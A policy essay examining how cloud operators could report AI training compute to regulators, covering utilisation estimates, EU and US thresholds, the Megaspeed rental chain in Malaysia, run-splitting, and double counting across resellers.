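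The operator can take the number of chips and the seconds from the bill, and the peak speed from the manufacturer. Neither source gives the utilisation, which strongly affects the result. At 40% utilisation the French company is well above the EU threshold, but at 20% the same rental yields only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below it. The rental crosses the threshold at about 24%.

Avellar and Grunewald would let an operator that cannot measure utilisation assume a default value. This makes the figure predictable and hard to dispute. However, utilisation is the only part of the formula that depends on how the customer used the chips. With a default value, the operation count therefore adds no information beyond the chip type and the hours.

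An example from Heim and colleagues shows that the peak speed needs care too. They write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With the 16-bit peak of 989.5 trillion, the formula gives considerably more:

60,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

On these assumptions, about 38,000 chips would be enough. The original figure would be right for a chip with a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second. Other choices would raise the total. Using an 8-bit format would double the H100's peak, and therefore the total at the same utilisation. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit peak twice as high as the one used here, but it applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. Regulators who wanted comparable reports would have to settle these choices in advance.

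A provider could measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Heim and colleagues point out that accelerators count the instructions they carry out, and that an operator can estimate the work from the flow of data to and from a chip's memory. Both methods normally require access to the machine, which is hard to get when a customer rents bare metal. Electricity use is easier to measure from outside, but it does not rise in proportion to the work done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with sensors attached. Even a perfect count would include everything the chips did in those 60 days, including failed experiments.

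Egan and Heim are therefore right that operators can convert hours into operations without looking at code, but the result is only an estimate. It is accurate enough to distinguish a customer at 10²³ operations from one at 10²⁶. It is much less useful for a customer within a factor of two or three of the threshold.

### How much can 12 million TPP do?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, uses capacity instead. It restricts exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million aggregate TPP.

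Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, in 90 days they perform:

758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At that rate, the 758 H100s would need 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Newer chips would not change this much, because it takes fewer of them to reach 12 million TPP. About 334 B200s have the same total TPP as 758 H100s and, at the same utilisation, do the same amount of computing.

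The American limit applies to the total capacity a data centre supplies to such companies, but applying it to one customer at a time shows how a limit on capacity differs from a limit on the size of a training run. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for a week has 13 times the capacity limit, but can perform only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. A company with 700 H100s never reaches the capacity limit, but could train a model above the EU threshold in about 14 months. A company that runs a chatbot on 1,000 H100s exceeds the capacity limit every day without training anything.

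The purpose of the rule determines which of these customers matters. The American government wants to limit certain companies' access to computing power for almost any use, with an exception for commercial recommender systems, so it makes sense to report capacity. European law attaches duties to particular models, but a report on capacity can only identify companies that might have built one.

### What counts towards one model

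Under the EU's AI Act and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's computing total includes pre-training, further training before release, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning would probably count too, because the model also trains on them. An operator may be unable to tell either kind of generation from ordinary inference, and the company training the model may have produced its synthetic data months earlier on another operator's chips.

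Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The French company's 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed that threshold if it started from a published model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but not if the original took 6 × 10²⁵.

The operator in Malaysia cannot apply this test from its own records, and the developer of the original model may not be much help. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not always disclose, or even track, exactly how much computing they used for their models.

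A developer and an operator can also count the same run honestly and get different totals. In training, the backward pass reuses some results of the forward pass. Storing them takes up memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them, which does not make the model more capable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

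*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between the operations a model requires and those the hardware performs, and suggests limiting the ratio between the two. Without an agreed convention, a developer could count 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that the operator counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵, and only the operator's count would exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

Number formats cause a similar problem. Under a threshold in operations, an 8-bit calculation counts the same as a 16-bit one. If a customer switches to 8 bits and the chips run twice as fast, an operator that still assumes the 16-bit peak will count only half the operations. TPP avoids this by including bit length, which the EU threshold leaves out.

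China's national statistics use yet another convention, converting all computing capacity to its theoretical peak in a 32-bit format, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. A regulator can convert Mauritian rupees into euros at a published rate, but to add up computing reports from two countries, it would need to know which format each used.

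Future hardware might be able to count the operations used to produce a particular model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a security processor for each accelerator to record how much computation went into every intermediate result. The security processor would send this record with the result to the next processor, as a "receipt" that others could verify. The tracking would have to be fairly detailed to avoid counting some operations twice.

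A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that the system must also log data that comes in from outside. Otherwise a developer could bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary training data, and the operations behind them would be left out of the total. The log would be small, about 30 megabytes for a million separate sources. The obstacle is that operators would have to install special hardware before they could offer such a count.

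### Adding up allocations

A bank can report a balance on 31 December because savings stay in the account until someone withdraws them, but an hour of chip time that a customer leaves idle cannot be used later. If the French company's 60 days ended in October, a year-end snapshot would show none of that use.

A computing report would therefore have to cover the whole year, as the CRS figures for interest and sale proceeds do. A yearly total would still be ambiguous, because the French company's 11.5 million chip-hours could also come from 1,315 chips running all year. To distinguish the two cases, the regulator needs the dates and the largest number of chips that the customer had at once.

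Adding up a customer's balances at several banks shows how much she has in them, but adding up a company's allocations from several cloud operators gives only an upper bound on the computing it put into any one model. If the company rented 2,000 chips from each of four operators for 60 days, it may have trained one model on all of them, trained a different model with each operator, or trained on one set of chips and served customers from the other three. The four bills don't show how far below the upper bound the largest training run was.

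Companies that want to avoid a threshold can divide training among several operators. Doing this in stages is easier than training in several places at once, which requires the chips to exchange results continually. The French company could rent 8,000 chips from one operator for 15 days, save the half-trained model, and continue training it with the next. Each of four operators would count about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold, although the finished model would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁵.

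Heim and colleagues propose that operators estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. At 40% utilisation, 8,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in 37 days, so each of the four operators could see that its customer was computing at the rate of a reportable run. Estimating the rate would also flag customers who needed a large cluster for only two weeks. A customer could respond by renting fewer chips, but its model would then take longer to train.

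Splitting also matters for limits on capacity. Morrison Foerster explains that the American threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data and operate as one. A company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres without taking any of them over the threshold, if those data centres had no other customers from the listed countries. It would have 7,000 chips, but would find it hard to use them all for one training run.

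To detect splitting, someone has to compare the operators' records. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection. Two operators would compare their lists of customers close to the threshold, and each would learn only which names were on both. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform modelled on the one American banks use to share signs of fraud.

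If every operator reported to one authority, as banks do under the CRS, they would need neither arrangement. The authority could also look for allocations that closely follow one another, or for large data transfers between operators. Heim and colleagues note that operators already meter the data entering and leaving their clusters. A half-trained model is a large file, but it might not stand out among the datasets that customers already move.

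### When the report arrives

Tax authorities normally exchange CRS data within nine months of the end of the year. If the French company started its run on 1 January 2026, it would pass 10²⁵ operations in early February and finish at the beginning of March. If computing reports followed the CRS timetable, the regulator in France might not hear of the run until September 2027.

A tax authority loses very little from a delay like this, because the tax is still owed and the authority can add interest and a penalty. But by September 2027 the French company could have sold access to its model for 18 months, or published it, and no authority can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A late report would still have some value, since the regulator could fine the company or order tests of a model still on the market. The report could also reveal that a developer had failed to notify the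 Commission, which the AI Act requires within two weeks of the developer reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

More frequent reports would help somewhat. Avellar and Grunewald suggest two a year, and operators in China already report their capacity every quarter. But even a quarterly report at the end of March would arrive after the French company had finished.

Reporting allocations has an advantage over reporting operations, because the operator knows the allocation when the customer signs the contract. Customers can reserve chips for days or months at a time, so an operator could report a large reservation before the work began, but it could report measured operations only after the chips had performed them. However, advance reports would reveal more about a company's plans, and some would turn out to be wrong when customers cancelled.

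### Thresholds that lose their meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates, the latest from 2025 and 2026, that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even a factor of 3 is a problem for a fixed threshold, because a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years.

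The same thing happens to limits on capacity. Suppose the French company needs 8,000 H100s for its 60-day run today. If that number fell by a factor of 3 each year, the company would need about 890 in two years. In three years it would need about 300, well below the 758 that make up 12 million TPP. At a factor of 60, it would need only 133 after one year. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that monitoring computing would probably stop working if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model. Inflation also makes thresholds in tax law out of date, but usually by only a few per cent a year.

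These rates are hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates by looking for models that match an earlier model's capability with less training compute, but it had too little data to determine whether progress depends on the scale of training. A rate that holds for mid-sized models may therefore be wrong for the largest models, which most thresholds are meant to cover.

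A developer can also reach a given capability with less training of its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pre-training. A developer can also use more computing for inference, by letting the model reason for longer or try many answers. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more inference.

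*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This could describe a model better than training compute alone, but it would be awkward to report, since the operator would first have to work out how much of a customer's computing was training and how much was inference.

Some critics conclude that quantity is the wrong criterion. A post on the blog Interconnected, written shortly before the American order of October 2023, supported treating cloud companies like banks but thought a computing threshold would become outdated too quickly. It argued that a regulator trying to stop hostile foreign users would want to know about a blacklisted company even if it ran a tiny job. Avellar and Grunewald concede that developing some weapons may not require an exceptional amount of computing.

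This criticism is strongest against schemes like the American one, which aim at particular customers. It is weaker against a scheme for checking whether ordinary companies obey AI rules abroad. The regulator in that case already knows that the French company exists and has nothing against it, but wants to know whether it has done something large enough to be subject to duties under the rules.

### Reporting the allocation alone

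Many of these difficulties go away if the operator reports only the allocation, meaning the type and number of chips, the dates, and perhaps how the chips were connected. The operator would not have to estimate utilisation or decide which operations belong to which model. The regulator would calculate the amount of computing, using the same assumptions for every operator.

Regulators could also redo the arithmetic later. If the EU lowered its threshold to 10²⁴ operations in 2028, they could use the 2026 allocations to identify companies that might have crossed the new line. They couldn't do this if operators had reported only the customers they judged to be above 10²⁵.

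Allocations are also very useful for ruling customers out. An H100 would take about 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations in a 16-bit format, or 1.4 million in an 8-bit one, even at 100% utilisation, which no real job achieves. A company that rented fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours from all operators combined cannot have carried out a training run of that size on rented H100s. The regulator could rule it out without questioning it, although the company might still have modified a larger model or used its own machines.

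Small rentals can be informative in aggregate. Heim and Egan recommend that the US government collect figures every six months on the amount of computing that operators supply to each region, including rentals below the threshold. A sudden rise in small rentals by customers in one country might mean that developers there were splitting up their training runs, or that they were renting chips for minor jobs to free their own chips for training.

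China's statistics suggest that reporting of this kind is practical, with operators able to report their hardware and officials able to check the reports. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, random inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. The statistics show how much computing capacity a region has but not which customers used it, so a bank-style scheme would also need the customers' names.

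Chip-hours would not, however, show the regulator how many operations a customer performed or how many of those went into training. The French company's allocation made 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations possible, but the company may have performed only 1.6 × 10²⁵, and its largest training run may have been a small part of that. Companies that serve popular chatbots would appear near the top of the list every year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of about one part training to four parts inference. If large rentals divide in the same way, most of the reported chip-hours would be used for inference.

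How many customers the regulator had to question would depend on the reporting threshold. At 1.4 million H100-hours, it would miss almost no run of 10²⁵ operations on rented chips, but would question many companies that had done nothing reportable. At 7 million, the amount such a run needs at 40% utilisation, it would question fewer companies but would miss the developers who used their chips most efficiently.

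## Which company in the rental chain would report, and about whom?

A report on an allocation has to name a customer, and some company has to file it. Under the CRS, the two are rarely difficult to identify, because the bank that owes a depositor her money also reports her account. In the example so far, the French company rents chips directly from the operator of a Malaysian data centre, so the operator would file a report on the French company. But one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may lease those chips and sell time on them through a reseller. The developer that trains a model may be the reseller's customer, and it has its own customers who pay to use the model.

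Egan and Heim define a compute provider as an entity that provides access to computing power and infrastructure. Almost every company in a rental chain fits that definition, so a law that used it would also have to specify which of them must report.

### One chain in Malaysia

The best-documented chain runs through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, installs them in other firms' data centres in South-East Asia and rents them out. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) includes Reuters' list of the largest deals, which names companies at almost every level of the chain.

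In one entry, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix buys 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips for $547 million from Aivres Systems, a Californian manufacturer. In another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, has a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules". These appear to be the same machines, because the numbers match, although Reuters does not say so. At the usual eight chips per server, they would contain 17,984 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 16 days at 40% utilisation.

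The table shows what each company would normally know from its place in the chain.

| Company | Whom it deals with | What it knows about the hardware | What it knows about the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aivres, which sells the servers | Speedmatrix | Type and number of servers | Nothing after delivery |
| Bridge Data Centres, one of the landlords | Megaspeed | Floor space and megawatts | Total electricity use |
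| Speedmatrix, which owns the servers | Its parent company, and Apex | Everything | Power and network traffic, and perhaps chip activity |
| Megaspeed, the parent company | Apex | Number of systems, dates and price | Whatever Speedmatrix tells it |
| Apex, which rents the computing | Other Alibaba companies, or outside customers | What its contract states | A lot if it runs the systems, little if it only buys for others |
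| The developer | Its own customers | The chips it can use | Everything about its own job |

The landlord could estimate how much computing is in its building from the power it sets aside for a tenant, but it would not learn from its lease who was using that computing. Bridge Data Centres, for example, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so that would be enough for somewhat more than 50,000 chips.

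The records end at Apex. They do not name the end users or show whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Apex describes its business as "providing procurement activities", which suggests that it buys for others. In July 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Alibaba provides about 20,000 Nvidia chips to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The report does not connect those chips to Megaspeed, but it shows that the chain can continue beyond Alibaba.

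Other chains are shorter. The Chinese company ByteDance is working with a single cloud firm, Aolani Cloud, to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If ByteDance uses the chips itself, Aolani could report the allocation much as a bank reports an account.

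### What the allegations against Megaspeed concern

US investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed broke export controls, and the main suspicion is that it sent restricted chips to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed, and inspected the company together with Singaporean officials that June. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

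Nobody has proved the allegation. The joint statement announced no charges, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex on a trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" of diversion, according to The Star's *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Officials did not have to show that any diversion had happened. Five days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed advanced Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. That link alone would not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

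Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. Alibaba told reporters that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*). Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had repeatedly visited Megaspeed's sites and found the chips "where they are supposed to be" (Tom's Hardware, *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, 2025).

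The smuggling allegation matters less to a reporting scheme than the rentals do. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could mostly rent restricted chips abroad without breaking American law. Even if Megaspeed smuggled nothing, regulators would still have had a chain of companies without identifying the developer using the chips. Nvidia's visits do not help, because counting servers in Malaysia does not show who is connecting to them.

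### What would a bank have asked?

A bank checks a company's identity, tax residence and owners, and may ask where the company gets its money. American cloud operators have no general duty to ask such questions. A fellow of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) that operators probably collect some information about their largest customers, and calls this "informal awareness", which falls short of verifying customers and reporting them.

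Megaspeed, which is owned by a Singapore company called Swiftdata, shows what a bank's questions would and would not reveal. Journalists who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found what appeared to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing either company, according to The Business Times' Chinese translation of a Straits Times article. Swiftdata's only director, Tan Yong Pong, also runs Megaspeed. Thairath Online, which relays an earlier Bloomberg investigation, describes Swiftdata as a shell company owned by Tan.

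A bank would want to know who is behind a shell company because that person normally benefits from the money in the account. A cloud reseller's customers use the computing, while its owner collects the profit. Even a perfect check of Megaspeed's ownership would therefore identify Tan, but an AI regulator would want to know about Apex and whoever Apex was buying for.

The question about money might have been more useful. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online, far too little for purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars. Apex prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity and took some of their assets as security. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* cites company records showing that Speedmatrix's equipment was pledged. A person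 familiar with the matter told Reuters that such prepayments are common, so they are no sign of wrongdoing, but they do indicate who the customer is.

Ownership checks work better when a shell company is itself the customer. The Straits Times used Singapore's company register to trace Apex through a Cayman Islands company to Alibaba. A developer that rents through a subsidiary can be found the same way if the register is accurate and open, which is less likely when the subsidiary is set up in a haven.

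### Shenzhen University's Amazon account

Resellers were already hiding customers before the large deals in Malaysia. In 2024 Reuters searched more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 state-linked organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. The four that named Amazon Web Services as their provider all went through Chinese intermediaries, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*.

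Shenzhen University paid a company called Yunda Technology 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon account that gave it access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The United States banned exports of both chips to China, but renting them over the internet was legal. The tender did not describe the project the university needed the servers for. Amazon said that it complied with all applicable laws.

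The documents don't make clear whether the account was in the university's name or Yunda's. If it was in Yunda's, a report from Amazon would have named a technology company that, as far as the article shows, is not on any American blacklist, and would not have named the university. Reuters found the university only because Chinese public bodies publish their purchases. A private company that used the same reseller would have left no such public record.

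A size threshold would have excluded this account, whichever company was responsible for reporting. At $2 an hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 H100-hours, which at 40% utilisation produce about 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-hundredth of the EU threshold. The case is therefore much more worrying for export controls aimed at particular users than for rules about large models.

In a second tender in the same article, closer to the scale that matters, a research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. A company in Hefei won the contract, but the published document did not name its cloud provider, and Reuters could not identify it. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so 4,000 of them would need roughly 230 days to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation.

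### Could regulators examine large customers one by one?

Supporters of reporting can answer that very few customers rent tens of thousands of chips, so an operator could send staff to meet each one, ask for its accounts and find out what it does. This is a good answer for direct rentals, and the Apex case shows that such checks can also work one level down the chain. Newspapers had no power to demand documents, but they identified Apex, its parent and some of its payments from company records and a few sources.

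A few direct customers can still serve many users. If Apex passes its chips to Alibaba's cloud business, they might serve thousands of small companies or train one very large model. The operator would have to examine Apex's customers to find out. A single developer can also be hidden behind many customers, if it rents from ten resellers that all get their chips from the same owner. The owner then sees ten medium-sized customers, none of which looks like a developer of a leading model.

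Examining even one uncooperative customer can take a long time. The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had announced no charges by late November 2026. This is an extreme case, because criminal investigators have to prove much more than a regulator who only wants a user's name. Still, a model could be on sale long before an examination was finished.

A check on a large customer also has to include its subsidiaries, which may have different names. Megaspeed had seven of them in five foreign markets. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Speedmatrix went on receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, according to a New York Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, but subsidiaries would need to be checked either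 way.

### Passing the duty down by contract

An operator's contract could instead require each reseller to identify its customers and impose the same requirement on them. The American rule of November 2026 gives companies a reason to do this because it can reach a customer's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need. Companies may have to amend both the data centre's contract with its customer and that customer's contracts with its own customers.

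Contracts give companies some power over each other. Bridge Data Centres replaced Megaspeed with another tenant in February 2026. The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* reports that a second landlord is ending an 18-megawatt rental to Speedmatrix, and that banks tightened the terms of their loans to Bridge's Malaysian site. All of this happened after the US government began investigating Megaspeed. The landlords could remove a tenant that had become a liability, but there is no sign that they had learned from their contracts who was using the tenant's chips.

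AI developers already pass conditions down in this way. Customers who use Anthropic's Claude model through Amazon must accept Anthropic's licence, which prohibits access from China. But VOA reported that Amazon's Chinese-language marketing named a Chinese games company as a Claude user. The company may have been entitled to use Claude, because in 2024 Anthropic still allowed foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms to do so. Outsiders could not tell whether the company was complying with the licence.

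A reseller also has a commercial reason to keep its customers' names from its supplier, since the supplier could sell to them directly at a lower price. Regulators could avoid this conflict by having resellers report directly to them. The reseller's contract would then only require it to show its supplier a receipt for the report, and the supplier would cut off service to any reseller without one. The supplier could not tell whether the report was true, but a reseller that filed a false one would risk a government penalty as well as the loss of its contract.

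### Counting the same chips three times, or not at all

Suppose the 17,984 chips pass from Speedmatrix to Megaspeed and then to Apex, which lets one developer use them all. The information the regulator receives then depends on which company reports.

| Who must report | What the regulator receives | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord | Megaspeed's name and a number of megawatts | No chip count and no developer |
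| The owner of the chips | 17,984 chips for Megaspeed | The owner's parent company looks like the user |
| Every company that rents them out | 17,984 chips each for Megaspeed, Apex and the developer | The total is 53,952, three times the real number |
| The last company before the developer | 17,984 chips for the developer | Nothing at all if Apex does not file |

Megaspeed's records contain this kind of overlap. The $13.3 billion includes about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, as well as deposits, loans and amendments to earlier deals. The units are also inconsistent. The Straits Times' list uses "computing modules" both for the 2,248 units in the $445 million agreement, about $198,000 each, and for 615 others with a deposit of $2.12 billion, about $3.4 million each. The larger ones are probably whole cabinets of 72 chips, like those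 in ByteDance's project. A regulator who treated the two kinds as equal would be wrong by a factor of nine.

The CRS avoids double counting by making the last financial institution in the chain report. If a bank's customer is a financial institution, the bank does not report the account, and the customer reports on its own clients. This works because financial institutions generally need a licence, so the authorities have a list of who should file. But a cloud reseller usually needs no licence. For some investment companies in countries outside the system, the CRS makes the bank report the people who control the company. Applied to a reseller, this rule would again give the owner's name, not the user's.

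A direct copy of the CRS would also leave Apex unreported. Under the CRS, banks do not report accounts held by companies whose shares trade regularly on a stock exchange, such as Alibaba, or by other companies in their corporate groups, because these pose little risk of tax evasion. The largest AI developers tend to be listed or to belong to listed groups, so a computing scheme would have to drop this exemption.

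A better method would be to require every company in the chain to report the chip-hours it received and those it passed on, naming the other party each time. Businesses that pay value-added tax already account for purchases and sales in a similar way. The regulator would subtract the chip-hours each company passed on from those it received, leaving zero for Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and Apex and the full amount for the developer. If Apex did not file, Megaspeed's report would still show that Apex had received the chip-hours, and the regulator would know whom to ask.

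The subtraction would not be exact, because a reseller also has unsold hours. A company that received 10 million chip-hours and passed on 7 million may have used the other 3 million itself or left the chips idle. The reports would also need a shared contract number, so that the regulator could match Megaspeed's sale to Apex's purchase even if the companies described the hardware differently.

The chain of reports would have to start with the owner of the chips. The owner is harder to hide than a reseller with one director and someone else's address, because tens of thousands of accelerators need a building and a large power supply, and their manufacturer has a record of the sale. Owners that use their own chips would need a separate rule, because they have no rental to report.

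## What have governments required of cloud operators so far?

No government seems to require every company in a rental chain to report the computing it receives and passes on. The United States has gone furthest towards regulating these chains. In January 2024 its Department of Commerce proposed that operators report certain foreign customers, much as banks do, but the proposal stalled. In November 2026 the department turned to export licences, and suppliers of AI chips now have to know who will rent them.

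### The proposal of January 2024

The proposal would have required American operators to establish the identity of their foreign customers and to stop dealing with foreign resellers that did not do the same. Yunda Technology, the reseller that sold Shenzhen University its Amazon account, would probably have had to keep records on the university.

The operator would also have had to tell the department about any transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity, such as finding weaknesses in software. It would have had 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates of the training run.

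The department planned to set the exact technical conditions later. The executive order of October 2023 behind this part of the proposal contained a provisional trigger, which was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. The speed alone implies a very large cluster:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s, at their 16-bit peak.

The French company, with 8,000 chips and 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been far below both thresholds. Very few customers anywhere could have met them in 2024, so operators would have filed hardly any reports.

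The proposal had problems beyond the Center for Democracy and Technology's objection that American law forbids operators to disclose customer records in this way. An operator can estimate the number of operations from a bill, but the department's draft definition also depended on what the model could be used for, which a bill doesn't show. The proposal also covered only American operators and their foreign resellers, so a customer who disliked the scheme could have moved to a Malaysian operator with its own chips, which would not have had to report anything.

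In January 2025 the new administration revoked the 2023 order, which had been the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order, but the department had not adopted them either by the spring of 2026.

### Is renting out a chip an export?

Export law was another possible route, but for years the US government's interpretation ruled it out. US export regulations cover goods, software and technology. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers them, concluded in an advisory opinion that they did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

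WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the operator is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The chips stay in the operator's building and the customer receives only the results. BIS similarly took the view that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it.

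As a result, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, and he introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to computing over the internet. The bill has passed the House, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, but had not become law by mid-November 2026. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

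### Partial measures, 2025 to May 2026

In January 2025, without waiting for Congress, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Approved data-centre companies could have built abroad without a separate licence for each site. In return, they would have reported to BIS and accepted limits on where they put their chips, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). One type of approval would have let companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips within that group of countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the reporting duties never had any effect.

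That same month BIS warned suppliers about foreign operators that train models for Chinese companies. A supplier might need a licence to ship chips to such an operator if it knew that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) adds that BIS threatened to blacklist operators that trained such models even if they had broken no rule. The warning depended on a model's purpose, which is the hardest thing for an operator to see, and did not mention any amount of computing.

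In January 2026, BIS set conditions for selling certain chips to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, required the Chinese buyer to run "rigorous" customer checks so that prohibited parties could not use the chips remotely.

BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that an older licence requirement for advanced chips still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that some exporters had wondered whether BIS had suspended it along with the Diffusion Rule. The older rule requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if they are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese group therefore could not avoid this requirement by having chips sent to a subsidiary in Malaysia.

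BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they had, provided they otherwise complied with the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The guidance therefore seems to have addressed Chinese companies that receive chips, but not those that rent them from somebody else.

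### How the rule of November 2026 works

The interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" has been in force since 19 November 2026. An interim final rule binds companies at once, while the government is still collecting comments. Its central provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (total processing performance) "to or for" certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit equals about 758 H100s.

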